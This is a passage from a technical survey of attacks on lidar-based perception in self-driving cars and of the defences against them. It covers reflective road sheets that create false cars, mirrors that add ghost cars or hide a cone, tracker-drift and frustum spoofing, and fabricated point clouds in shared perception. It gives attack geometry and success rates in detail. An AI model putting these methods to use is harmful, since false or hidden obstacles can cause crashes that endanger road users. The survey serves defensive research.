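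To test this explanation, they relabelled KITTI using a rule like the nuScenes dataset's, which labels only objects with lidar points. A PointPillars detector trained on the new labels was much less vulnerable. The attack failed on detectors trained on nuScenes or on the Lyft dataset, which has a similar rule. The relabelling is stronger evidence than the results on those datasets because it changed the labels but not the scans.

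The type of detector matters too. PointRCNN never reported a false car, although it was also trained on KITTI. It picks out the points that belong to objects and then builds boxes from them, and an empty patch has no points to build a box from. PointPillars and SECOND-IoU divide the scene into columns or cells and compute features for the whole map, so missing road points change their input.

Hau and colleagues' statement therefore holds for only some detectors. Even the vulnerable ones may not have learned about shadows, and have probably learned instead to associate a car with the empty space in its footprint. A lidar behind a real car measures mainly the car's rear, and the ground under the rest of the car has no points. The false car's box lies almost on top of the void, whereas a real shadow lies behind the object. The most effective voids were also nearly rectangular and about as long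 as a car, while a real car's shadow is far longer.

### How the researchers chose the shape

In the 2024 version, the researchers deleted the road points inside a rectangle, ran the detector, and moved the rectangle until the false car's confidence score was as high as possible. Then they tried different angles. They had to repeat this search for every street. In each simulated scene, they searched using one scan and tested on 50 others. PointPillars detected a false car in every scan of a bare, flat road. In ten city scenes, it detected one in 58% of scans on average, but individual scenes ranged from 4% to 100%.

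In 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues looked for a single shape that would work over a range of distances. They described the void as a trapezoid with sides a and b and length l, simulated scans of it from 7 to 17 m away, and gave each shape the score

S(a, b, l) = Σ I(C(dᵢ, a, b, l) > τ)

Here C is the detector's confidence that a car stands on the void when the void is at distance dᵢ. I is 1 if this confidence exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. S counts the distances at which a car is detected, and the best shape is the one with the highest count. A shape that only just passes the threshold at every distance scores higher than one that produces very confident detections at only a few distances.

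The experiments used a detection threshold of 0.1, the default of the software. A driving system that ignores low scores would report fewer of these false cars. (In the tests of the mirror defence described below, the threshold was 0.35.)

### Where the false car appears

These are the distances at which the attack worked nearly every time in one simulated street:

| Detector | Lidar | Distance to the void |
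|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Ouster OS1-64 | 11–21 m |
| SECOND-IoU | Ouster OS1-64 | 8–23 m |
| PointRCNN | Ouster OS1-64 | Never |
| PointPillars | Hesai Pandar 40P | 11–27 m |
| PointPillars | Velodyne VLS-128 | 4–12 m and 21–30 m |

The same shape worked in four other simulated streets, over similar distances. Mounting the lidar 30 cm higher moved the effective range outwards to between 15 and 22 m.

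With the VLS-128, the detector did not report a false car between 14 and 18 m, where the lidar's rings on the road are less than 0.57 m apart. The attack worked at shorter distances, where the rings are about 1.1 m apart. Denser rings outline the void more clearly, but Kobayashi and colleagues explain that they had optimised the shape for the wider ring spacing of a different lidar. The network was also trained on KITTI's 64-laser scans, so the false car seems to depend on a familiar pattern of gaps and not just on an empty area.

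The simulation assumed a sheet that returns no light, which is close to what the researchers measured. On five real lidars, one of them without a rotating head, a reflective sheet removed an average of 96.5% to 99.8% of the road points. Dirt, damage or water droplets can make the sheet visible to the lidar.

Outdoors, they placed a sheet on a road and recorded 50 scans from each of five distances with a stationary OS1-64. These are the shares of scans with a false car:

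| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The attack works on a real road, but over a shorter range than the simulation predicted, especially against SECOND-IoU. The researchers attribute the shorter range to measurement noise. Fifty scans from a stationary lidar are nearly identical, so a result of 98% at one spot is weak evidence of what would happen a metre away.

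Outdoors, the attack worked against PointPillars over a stretch somewhere between 5 and 15 m long. A car at 50 km/h would cross it in 0.4 to 1.1 seconds, or four to eleven scans. A tracker that requires six detections in a row, like the typical one Xiao and colleagues describe, might never accept the false car.

Adding a camera doesn't necessarily help. Kobayashi and colleagues combined PointPillars with a camera detector and counted an object if either reported it. The camera detector found nothing on the sheet, but the system still reported the false car.

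### Rays that pass through the false car

*WIP: Shadow Hack*, a longer 2024 paper by the same group, argues that Shadow-Catcher cannot flag the attack, because the attack removes points and so includes a shadow. This is doubtful, because Shadow-Catcher checks for points behind the detector's box, and a sheet the size of a car does not remove the points on the road there.

Suppose the false car's box stretches from 10 to 15 m ahead and is 1.5 m high. From KITTI's lidar height of 1.73 m, a ray that meets the road 20 m away enters the box 0.87 m above the ground and leaves it at 0.43 m. A real car would have stopped this ray, but the lidar records the road at 20 m, well inside the 98 m shadow that such a car should cast. This should give both Shadow-Catcher and CARLO, the earlier check that counts rays passing through a box, good evidence that the car is false.

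Kobayashi and colleagues propose a simpler defence, BBValidator. It counts the lidar points inside each box the detector reports and deletes the box if there are too few. Because a box often includes some of the road, it can first raise the bottom of the box. They tested it on 111 scans in which the attack had succeeded. A minimum of eight points was enough to delete every false car when the bottom was raised by 5 cm, but the minimum had to be 19 when it was not raised.

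BBValidator hardly changed PointPillars' average precision on normal KITTI scenes, which was 77.29% without it. Across all settings, the change ranged from a loss of 0.0004 percentage points to a gain of 0.0128. The evaluation did not measure running time, but counting the points in a few boxes takes little computation compared with running the detector.

Average precision can hide the errors that matter here, though. The real cars at risk of being lost are the distant or mostly hidden ones with only a few points, which a detector often misses anyway. In a separate test with real vehicles, a high minimum number of points made the lidar part of the system lose some vehicles that only the camera still detected.

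The rule also helps an attacker who wants to hide something. If a removal attack leaves six points on a pedestrian and the detector still detects the pedestrian, BBValidator deletes the box. Cao and colleagues found the same side effect with CARLO in their 2022 tests. The 111 scans came from an attack designed without BBValidator in mind. An adaptive attacker would only have to add a few points above the void.

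### Following one ray off a mirror

A sheet on the ground sends most of the light into the sky, but an upright mirror can send it to another surface, and the lidar then records a point in the wrong place. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses this effect to add and remove objects.

Suppose that a ray leaves the lidar straight ahead and hits a mirror 6 m away, which stands at 45 degrees to the ray. If v is the direction of the incoming ray and n the direction perpendicular to the mirror (both vectors of length 1), the reflected ray has the direction

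v′ = v − 2(v · n)n

With the first coordinate pointing forward and the second to the left, v is (1, 0) and n is (−0.71, 0.71). This gives v′ = (0, 1), so the ray turns left. After another 4 m it hits the door of a parked car, which scatters the light, and some of the light returns to the lidar by the same route.

The lidar measures only the total travel time, which is 67 nanoseconds. It calculates a distance of

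d = 6 m + 4 m = 10 m

and places the point 10 m away in the direction in which it sent the pulse. The real door is 6 m ahead and 4 m to the left. The false point is straight ahead, 4 m behind the mirror, exactly where a person looking into the mirror would see the door.

The other rays that hit the parked car by way of the mirror behave in the same way, so the lidar records a mirror image of the car, or ghost. It records the surroundings in mirror image too. When a ray passes just over the parked car's roof and lands on the road beyond, the lidar puts that road point behind the ghost. No ray reaches the ground in the parked car's shadow, so the mirror image of that ground stays empty and the ghost has a shadow as well.

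A ghost made with only a few false laser pulses lacks such a shadow, but a mirror redirects every ray that hits it. The illusion ends at the mirror's edge, though, because rays that pass above or beside the mirror still measure the real road.

### Ghost cars and Autoware

In the tests with added objects, a car with a roof-mounted lidar approached a turn at about 8 km/h, and a mirror beside the road reflected the car's own side. False points appeared behind the mirror in every trial, and larger mirrors produced more of them. With the smallest mirror, Autoware's detector reported an "unknown" object. It reported a car with 65% confidence when the mirror was larger and 74% when it was the largest.

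When Autoware drove the car, it stopped for the ghost in every successful attack. The angle of the mirror determined how early the ghost appeared. In the worst case, Autoware detected the ghost only a few metres ahead, during the turn, and braked abruptly.

The team also simulated the attack in CARLA. A car travelling at over 25 km/h stopped within about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Even a ghost of about 25 points caused emergency braking.

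The road test is much better evidence than the simulation. For the simulation, the team fitted formulas to their recordings, including one for the ghost's sideways offset:

X = 0.98 · d · tan(2θ) − 0.05

where d is the distance to the mirror in metres and θ its angle. As printed, this formula has no value at 45 degrees, one of the three angles tested, because tan 90° is undefined. The simulation also adds a compact cloud of points to each scan and deletes nothing, so the road behind the ghost stays visible. It can show how a driving system reacts to a ghost, but a shadow check tested on it would face a much easier task than on a real mirror.

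### Hiding a cone without leaving a void

For the removal tests, the researchers put a 50 cm traffic cone 4 m in front of a stationary car and a mirror between the two. They tried four mirror angles, with about 200 scans for each. The cone's points disappeared in every configuration.

With the mirror in front of the cone, Autoware marked the area as free space. According to the paper, the lidar still recorded returns from the ground there, so the road seemed to continue through the cone. An ordinary board would also have hidden the cone, but the car would have detected the board.

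The false road is so convincing because the mirror image of a flat road in an upright mirror is a continuation of the same flat road. Suppose an upright mirror faces a lidar from 8 m away, and the lidar is mounted 2.2 m above the road, as on the test car. A ray aimed at the road 10 m ahead hits the mirror 0.44 m above the ground, reflects back and meets the road 2 m in front of the mirror. This path is as long as the direct path to the road at 10 m would have been, so the lidar places a point 10 m ahead at the height of the road. The image is still a continuation of the road when the mirror is turned to the left or right, which fits the result that all four angles worked.

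The cone's shadow disappears along with the cone, and the lidar records road where it should record a void. The shadow search of 2022 would find neither the obstacle's points nor an empty region, Fake Shadow Detection would find no unexplained void, and the azimuth check would find no gap. *Seeing is Deceiving* notes more generally that methods that look for missing data are likely to overlook the attack.

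The evidence covers one small object, at one distance, in front of a stationary car. The mirror has to intercept every ray that would otherwise hit the obstacle, so hiding a pedestrian would take a much larger mirror, unless the mirror stood very close to the lidar. The mirror is also an obstacle, and a car that kept driving would hit it before reaching the cone.

### A shadow check on the mirror

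Bouferroum and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the attack, developed MirrorGuard in 2026 to delete mirror ghosts from the point cloud. They first report how older checks did on recordings of the real attack. CARLO missed all 191 ghosts when the bounding box fitted tightly, and Shadow-Catcher's scores did not separate the ghosts from real vehicles. These results are to be expected, because the ghosts have proper shadows.

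MirrorGuard examines the mirror's shadow instead of the ghost's. A mirror is opaque, so the lidar can't directly measure anything behind it. Any points the scan shows there must come from laser light that took an indirect path.

The program first sets aside the road points and groups the rest with DBSCAN. It then looks for large, flat, upright surfaces that are much brighter than their surroundings, which could be mirrors. For a recorded point p and a point m on the suspected mirror, it calculates

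λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

where n is again the direction perpendicular to the mirror. λ tells how far along the line from the lidar to p the mirror's plane lies. In the example with the parked car, λ is 0.6, because the ray meets the mirror after 6 of the 10 m. If λ is between 0 and 1 and the crossing point lies within the mirror's outline, p is behind the mirror and probably false.

A second clue is that ghosts are dimmer than real objects. The light hits the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects a share ρ of the light leaves only ρ² of it, or 81% if the mirror reflects 90%. The ghosts in the recordings had 14% to 17% of the brightness of other objects at the same distance. The double reflection accounts for only part of this difference, so the reflected surface and the angle of the light probably matter more.

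MirrorGuard also has to detect a ghost several times, usually in four scans, before it deletes the points. Until then, it holds back all returns from the direction of the suspected mirror and immediately passes on the rest, about 95% of a scan.

### How well MirrorGuard works

Bouferroum and colleagues tested the program on nine recordings of the attack on the real car and in a new simulation that traces the reflected rays properly. These are the main results:

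| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ghost's points deleted, real recordings | 96.3% |
| Deleted points that were false, real recordings | 98.3% |
| Other points wrongly deleted, real recordings | 483 of 22.9 million |
| Simulated drives in which Autoware stopped for the ghost | 20 of 20 without MirrorGuard, 0 of 20 with it |
| Simulated drives in which a following car crashed | 5 of 5 without MirrorGuard, 0 of 5 with it |
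| Average time per scan | 59 ms on a server processor |

The rate of 483 in 22.9 million is low partly because most of those points were nowhere near a mirror. MirrorGuard deleted 48 of the 33,906 real points in the region behind the detected boards, or 0.14%, which is still low. After filtering, the detector CenterPoint still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before.

On the real recordings, CenterPoint labelled the ghost a car in only 13 of 216 scans, but Autoware also brakes for unlabelled objects. With the largest mirror, the ghost lay in the car's path in 41 of 85 scans before filtering and in one afterwards. Deleting the ghost's points therefore protects the car better than correcting the detector's boxes would.

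The real recordings all come from one campus, with the same car and the same kind of mirror. MirrorGuard has no trained network, but its designers used the characteristics of this attack to set the limits of one alarm. They also made the ghosts in the data about twice as bright, to imitate an attacker who knows the brightness test. This lowered the share of deleted points to 89% on the recordings and 82% in simulation. With the brightness test switched off, the share was 89% on the recordings and 80% in simulation, regardless of the ghosts' brightness.

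Speed matters as well. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the ghost in two of ten simulated drives, because it was visible in only three scans. (In those two drives, Autoware's tracker hardly registered the ghost either.)

The delay could be a more serious problem. Returns that MirrorGuard holds back reach Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A car at 30 km/h travels 6 m in 0.73 seconds. MirrorGuard selects these returns by direction, so it would presumably also delay returns from a pedestrian who stepped in front of a suspected mirror. Shop windows and glass façades could trigger the same delay, and Bouferroum and colleagues leave a dedicated test of façades and wet roads to future work.

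MirrorGuard does not restore hidden objects, and its designers exclude hiding attacks from its scope. It would probably do nothing in the cone test, because the false points lie on the road surface and the program sets road points aside before looking for ghosts. A version that deleted the false points would leave a void behind the mirror, which would at least stop the car from treating the area as free. No filter could restore the cone's own points, however, because the lidar never recorded them.

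### When a void no longer means an obstacle

The flat sheet shows that someone can deliberately put a void on the road, and it is not obvious how a car should respond. The shadow search of 2022 would ignore the void because no points stand in front of it. Fake Shadow Detection would also ignore it, because a car-sized patch covers about 7 square metres of road and the alarm needs about 50. A system that treats every unexplained void as a hazard would stop for the sheet, even if its detector was immune to the attack, but it would also stop for a ditch, which is a real hazard and leaves much the same gap.

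The cone behind the mirror shows that an unbroken road surface in the point cloud does not prove the road is clear, because the points can belong to a different stretch of road.

Shadow-Catcher treats an object with no void behind it as a ghost. This works for the false car on the sheet but fails for the mirror itself, which is solid even though the space behind it is full of points. If a few returns from the mirror's frame led a detector to draw a box around it, Shadow-Catcher would find an orderly stretch of road where the shadow should be, classify the mirror as a ghost and reject a real obstacle in the car's path. MirrorGuard does the opposite, keeping the surface and deleting the points behind it. Choosing correctly between the two requires evidence that the void can't provide, such as the surface's brightness and flatness.

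## 2021 to 2026: checks that use time, other sensors and other vehicles

A void in a single scan can be the shadow of a hidden pedestrian, but a wet patch of road or a reflective sheet can also cause one. Earlier scans can often help identify the cause, because a pedestrian whom the lidar detected a tenth of a second ago can't have gone far. A second sensor or another car can also help if it has a view of the same place.

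### Predicting what the next scan should contain

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a program that compares a detector's boxes with a forecast. The program gives the 20 previous scans to a network called MotionNet, which predicts whether each cell of a map seen from above should now contain a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian, something else or background. The program then lays the detector's boxes over this map and flags an object if the most common category under its box differs from the box's label. When a fake car suddenly appears, its box covers cells where the network predicted background, so the program flags it.

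You and colleagues added a ghost about 8 m ahead of the car in 362 scans from the nuScenes dataset. These are the shares of successful ghosts that 3D-TC2 flagged:

| Detector | False cars | False pedestrians | False cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 98.6% | 56.9% | 95.0% |
| SECOND | 98.3% | 47.5% | 45.8% |

The check works well for cars but catches only about half of the false pedestrians. It catches 95% of the false cyclists, but it would presumably flag many real ones too, because in normal scans MotionNet gave the right label to fewer than 10% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes. Each ghost existed in only one scan. One that lasted longer would appear in the earlier scans used to make the forecast. You and colleagues left such attacks to future work.

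Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, compared points instead of boxes, because detectors often draw poor boxes around small objects. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how each lidar point moved from one scan to the next.
2. Use these estimates to shift the points of ten earlier scans to where they should be now, and lay them over the new scan.
3. Group all the points with DBSCAN.
4. Delete every group that contains a point from the earlier scans. Any group that remains consists only of new points and may be a ghost.

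A ghost can spoil the first step, because a program that matches each point with its nearest neighbour in the next scan may conclude that real points moved towards the false ones. The method therefore minimises

L = L_chamfer + 2 · L_coherence

The first term measures how far the shifted points are from the nearest points in the next scan, and vice versa. The second is

L_coherence = (1/N²) · Σ M_ij · ‖f_i − f_j‖²

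where N is the number of clustered points and f_i the estimated motion of point i. M_ij is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. If a whole car moves forward by a metre, this term is zero. If only half of its points do, every pair with one point in each half adds to the total, so the program avoids estimates that tear objects apart.

The method flagged 97.2% of false cars, 98.3% of false cyclists and 95.2% of false pedestrians when these ghosts had up to 200 points, with false alarms in 4.5% of normal scans. It flagged only 85.4% of sparser false cars, which had at most 64 points, and its false alarm rate rose to 9.3%. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for the two kinds of ghost, and on the road the kind of ghost would not be known in advance.

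Even with a false alarm rate of 4.5%, a car that scans ten times a second would get a false alarm about every two seconds on average. The calculation also takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m. Using coarser data reduces the delay to 0.7 seconds and retains about 87% of the original accuracy.

### A pedestrian who vanishes

Neither program, as published, checks for objects that disappear. 3D-TC2 starts from the detector's boxes, and a hidden pedestrian has no box. In Cho's method, the pedestrian's points from earlier scans form a separate group, and the fourth step deletes that group because it contains earlier points.

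Chengzeng You and colleagues expect 3D-TC2 to notice an abrupt hiding attack, but didn't test this. The program would have to reverse its comparison and look for predicted objects that have no box. They say it would fail if the object was hidden from the start, as with a specially shaped obstacle already on the road when the car approached. Cho and colleagues leave removal attacks to future work.

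To see what such a reversed check could do, suppose a car is driving at 30 km/h and has been tracking a pedestrian who is now 20 m ahead, crossing at 1.4 m/s. By the next scan, the car has moved 83 cm and the pedestrian 14 cm. Meanwhile, an attacker has erased a 5-degree sector containing the pedestrian's points, which leaves an empty wedge about 1.7 m wide at the pedestrian's distance.

From this scan alone, the wedge could just as well be erased empty road. The track supplies what the wedge lacks, namely a recent position. The program can then examine the rays aimed at the place where the pedestrian should be:

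| What the rays return | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Points closer to the car | Something is blocking the view | Keep the track |
| Road or walls beyond that place | The pedestrian has moved away | Look nearby, then drop the track |
| Nothing | The lidar has no data there | Keep the track and slow down |

In this case the rays return nothing, and nobody has appeared beside the wedge. The lidar still measures the road on both sides, so a pedestrian who walked out of the wedge would become visible. Until someone does, the car should assume that the pedestrian is still inside. Without returns from the wedge, it has no evidence that would justify dropping the track, although the void doesn't prove that the pedestrian is there.

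The second row of the table is the weak point. When an attacker moves points backwards, or replaces them with points at random distances, many of the false points lie beyond the pedestrian, which makes the place look clear. The program should therefore accept only returns that fit the road or the background it measured earlier. Returns from a mirror that reflects a stretch of road could still pass this test.

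The tracker's memory also matters, because it helps protect people whom the car has already detected but works against those it hasn't. The typical tracker that Xiao and colleagues describe starts tracking an object after six detections in a row and drops it after two seconds without one. Real attacks fail in some scans, and *ATLAS* includes such failures in its simulations. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 95% of scans, independently each time, the chance that it succeeds in 20 scans in a row, enough to end an existing track, is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. But a pedestrian who was hidden from the beginning would have to be visible in six scans in a row to be tracked, and the chance of that in any given six scans is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million.

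### Changing a track gradually

An attacker can also avoid sudden changes. Hallyburton and colleagues tested this with their frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real vehicle. Their tracker predicts where each object should be and accepts a new measurement only if

g = zᵀ · Q⁻¹ · z

is below a threshold that 99% of honest measurements would meet. Here z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and Q describes how uncertain that difference is. In one dimension, g is the square of the error divided by its variance, and the threshold is 6.6. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the tracker accepts errors of up to 1.3 m. Several accepted errors in the same direction can shift a track by many metres.

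In an example from Hallyburton and colleagues, one car follows another on a motorway at 25 m/s, at a constant distance. The attack placed 60 false points behind the leading car, a little farther away in each of five scans. Within a second, the tracker calculated that the leading car was accelerating away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up the following car. They ran this attack on recorded data. In physical tests, they moved false points steadily behind a car, but both the attacking equipment and the victim's lidar were stationary.

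A gradual attack like this gets past the tracker, but the leading car keeps most of its own points in each scan, so a program that groups points without using a detector should still find the car. When an attack erases the pedestrian from the scan, the evidence remains only in the track.

### What cameras and radar add

A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a car 1.5 m high at 25 m looks as tall as a van 1.92 m high at 32 m. Recognising the type of vehicle narrows the range of possible distances but leaves an uncertainty of several metres.

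This still rules out ghosts in places where the camera shows an empty road. Hallyburton and colleagues tested ordinary ghosts against four systems that combine a camera with a lidar. Three of them generally reported a false object less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

The frustum attack exploits the missing distance. In one example, a car 25 m away had 238 real points, but 20 false points 7 m behind it were enough to make the Frustum PointNet system move its box to the false position. The attack could also make cars undetectable. Every system except EPNet could be made to miss about half of the vehicles at 35 m, given a suitable number and distance of false points. This is a best case for the attacker, because the researchers tried many combinations of number and distance on each vehicle and counted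 it as vulnerable if any of them worked.

They also tested the attack against the two occlusion checks for ghosts, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher:

| System | False objects that passed CARLO | False objects that passed Shadow-Catcher | Real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet (camera and lidar) | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet (camera and lidar) | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
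| AVOD (camera and lidar) | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet (camera and lidar) | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars (lidar only) | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

In every row, Shadow-Catcher rejected real objects more often than false ones. Being placed in a real car's shadow helps the false objects avoid rejection. The high rejection rate for real objects is harder to explain, since Shadow-Catcher's developers had reported 6.9%. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the developers had tuned the settings on their test data and used hand-drawn boxes instead of a detector's. But the version that Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt may also have been worse than the original.

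An attacker can also use CARLO to hide objects. CARLO deletes a box when too many rays seem to pass through it, so false points placed behind a real car can make CARLO delete the car's box. With 200 points, this worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 m away.

A camera could confirm that the vanished pedestrian is still standing in the direction of the void, and the last lidar measurement before the pedestrian vanished gives the distance. This helps only if the car acts on what the camera detects. The fusion systems that failed against the Physical Removal Attack in 2022 needed lidar points to confirm or locate an object. An attacker can also make a single object that fools both sensors, as the reshaped traffic cone of 2021 did.

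Radar measures distance with radio waves, so false laser pulses don't affect it. It also measures how fast an object is approaching, which would reveal that the gap in the motorway example was constant. But it measures direction less precisely, which makes it harder to separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. For mirrors, *Seeing is Deceiving* suggests thermal cameras, since a ghost gives off no heat. Bouferroum and colleagues note that warm surroundings, rain and a dirty lens weaken this method.

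### Two lidars, two shadows

A shadow points away from the lidar that records it, so two lidars in different places record different shadows of the same object. For example, suppose a pedestrian 0.6 m wide is 10 m directly ahead of lidar A, and lidar B is on a car in the next lane, level with A and 3.5 m to its left. A's shadow extends straight ahead from the pedestrian. B's rays reach the pedestrian from the left, so its shadow slants to the right. At 20 m ahead of the lidars, the centre of B's shadow is 3.5 m to the right of A's, and at 30 m it is 7 m to the right.

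The two shadows cross at the pedestrian and separate about 2 m farther on, so each lidar measures most of the road in the other's shadow. If the voids in the two scans cross at one spot, an obstacle probably stands there, even if neither scan contains any points from it. A wet patch is unlikely to produce this pattern, because its void stays in the same place on the map and doesn't point away from each lidar.

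If the lidars were only 1 m apart on the same roof, the shadows would overlap up to 15 m behind the pedestrian, and the crossing point would be much less precise.

An attacker who erases the pedestrian from lidar A's scan leaves lidar B's scan unchanged. The car then has an empty wedge in A's scan and a group of points from B inside that wedge, which is enough to brake for. To hide the pedestrian completely, the attacker has to attack both lidars at the same time.

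This protection is weaker against physical objects. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) points out that one specially shaped object may compromise several lidars, because they all measure the same misleading surface. A mirror can also fool two lidars, because the mirror image of a parked car lies at the same position for every viewer. Two lidars facing the mirror would both detect a false car at that position. Only a lidar with a view past the mirror would measure what is really there.

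### Sharing point clouds between cars

Connected cars could provide such views by exchanging their measurements, which is called collaborative perception. This lets a car detect a pedestrian who is hidden behind a truck but visible to another car. An attacker can also use it to hide objects without a laser, by joining with their own car and sending false data.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied this attack in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023). Cars may share raw point clouds, the intermediate results of a neural network or finished bounding boxes, so the attack can change the data at several stages. Shadows matter mainly when cars share raw point clouds.

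Suppose that the attacker's lidar is 1.73 m above a flat road and a ray hits a pedestrian 10 m away at a height of 0.87 m. Without the pedestrian, the ray would have reached the road at

D = 10 · 1.73 / (1.73 − 0.87) = 20 m

The attacker deletes the point on the pedestrian and adds one on the road at 20 m. The attacker does the same for every other ray that hit the pedestrian, but adds no point if the ray would have gone beyond the sensor's range. This fills the shadow with the points an empty road would have returned.

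The edited cloud has one point per ray, no unexplained void and no gap in azimuth, so the shadow search of 2022 and both of Cao and colleagues' defenses against the removal attack would find nothing. No other check on that cloud alone could do much better, since a careful attacker can also imitate the usual measurement noise. The attacker can be this precise by editing a file, though spoofing a real lidar with the same precision is difficult.

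However, when Zhang and colleagues replaced a vehicle's points with ground points, the vehicle disappeared from the victim's results only 5% of the time. This is probably because the victim combines the edited point cloud with its own and those of other cars. The false ground points don't remove the real points on the vehicle, so the detector can still find it.

A more successful version covers the vehicle with points that form a false shape and confuse the detector. This hid the vehicle in 87.3% of 300 simulated scenarios, counting it as hidden only if no detection box overlapped it at all. But it also puts points back where the vehicle stands, so a program that groups points without recognising objects could find them. The clean edit passes a shadow check, but it rarely hides anything that another car can measure.

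Attackers can make false objects obey the rules of occlusion too. CARLO flagged 77.7% of the false objects in one version of the attack. When the attackers let no rays pass through the false object, CARLO did little better than guessing, and more than 70% of the attacks still succeeded.

### Comparing free and occupied space

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), compares the cars' measurements. Each car divides the road around it into occupied, free and unknown areas and sends this map to the others. Groups of points above the ground count as occupied. The area up to the nearest such group in each direction counts as free, and the area behind it counts as unknown. CAD also estimates how objects are moving to correct for slight differences in the times of the scans.

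If O_i is the area that car i marks as occupied and F_j the area that car j marks as free, the first check looks for conflicts:

O_i ∩ F_j

The second check compares the combined map with the detector's boxes, Y. An occupied area outside every box, O − Y, suggests that an object has been hidden, and a box that overlaps free space, Y ∩ F, suggests a ghost. If an attacker claims that the pedestrian's position is free, this conflicts with an honest car's map. If the attacker marks the position as unknown to avoid the conflict, the second check still finds an occupied area without a box.

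The paper's summary reports a detection rate of 91.5% with less than 3% false positives. In the detailed results, the rate for hidden vehicles is lower, at 81.2% when the cars shared raw point clouds and 83.6% when they shared intermediate results. In recordings from three real cars on a test site, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car at 60 km/h covers 25 m in that time and needs 20 m to brake, according to Sato and colleagues, which leaves about 0.3 seconds to react.

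Pedestrians are harder to protect because they occupy so little space. When the attack hid pedestrians, the check found 38.2% of all detection errors, including ordinary ones far from the cars, and had a false positive rate of 13.9%. (The paper prints these two labels the other way round, but its comparison with vehicles only makes sense in this order.)

CAD also needs at least one honest car with a view of the place in question. The simulation used three to five connected cars, and the honest ones together covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. A lone connected car on an ordinary street would have only its own map. A clean edit is most dangerous in that situation, because no other car's data can supply the missing points or contradict the false ones.

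The defence could also fail if someone attacked the car's own lidar, a case that Zhang and colleagues exclude. The basic version of the method counts a sector as free if it has no points above the ground, so it would count an erased sector as free. Each car also gives its own map priority over those of other cars, so the attacked car would remove from the combined map a pedestrian whom its neighbours had correctly reported. The first check would still raise an alarm about the conflict. Marking voids as unknown would avoid the problem.

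Later work suggests that attacks and defences will both keep developing. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that evades anomaly detection and leads to unsafe driving through a planned sequence of changes to the positions of objects in shared data. The paper also proposes a defence that examines individual objects and is better at detecting small local changes.

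### Robotaxis on public roads

Commercial robotaxis don't depend on a single lidar. Waymo's sixth-generation system was announced in August 2024 with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Hallyburton and colleagues say that Waymo, Baidu's Apollo and NVIDIA's DRIVE combine several sensors and track objects over time. An attack that works on one VLP-16 and one detector therefore may not work on these systems.

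A list of sensors doesn't show how the software resolves disagreements between them, though. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the car brakes when a camera detects a pedestrian in a direction where the lidar has no data, which is the important question for hiding attacks.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone using a lidar hiding attack against a self-driving car on a public road outside research. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a failed attempt might leave only a few seconds of missing points. An operator could easily blame those on rain, glare or a faulty sensor, and investigators would need the raw scans to tell the difference.
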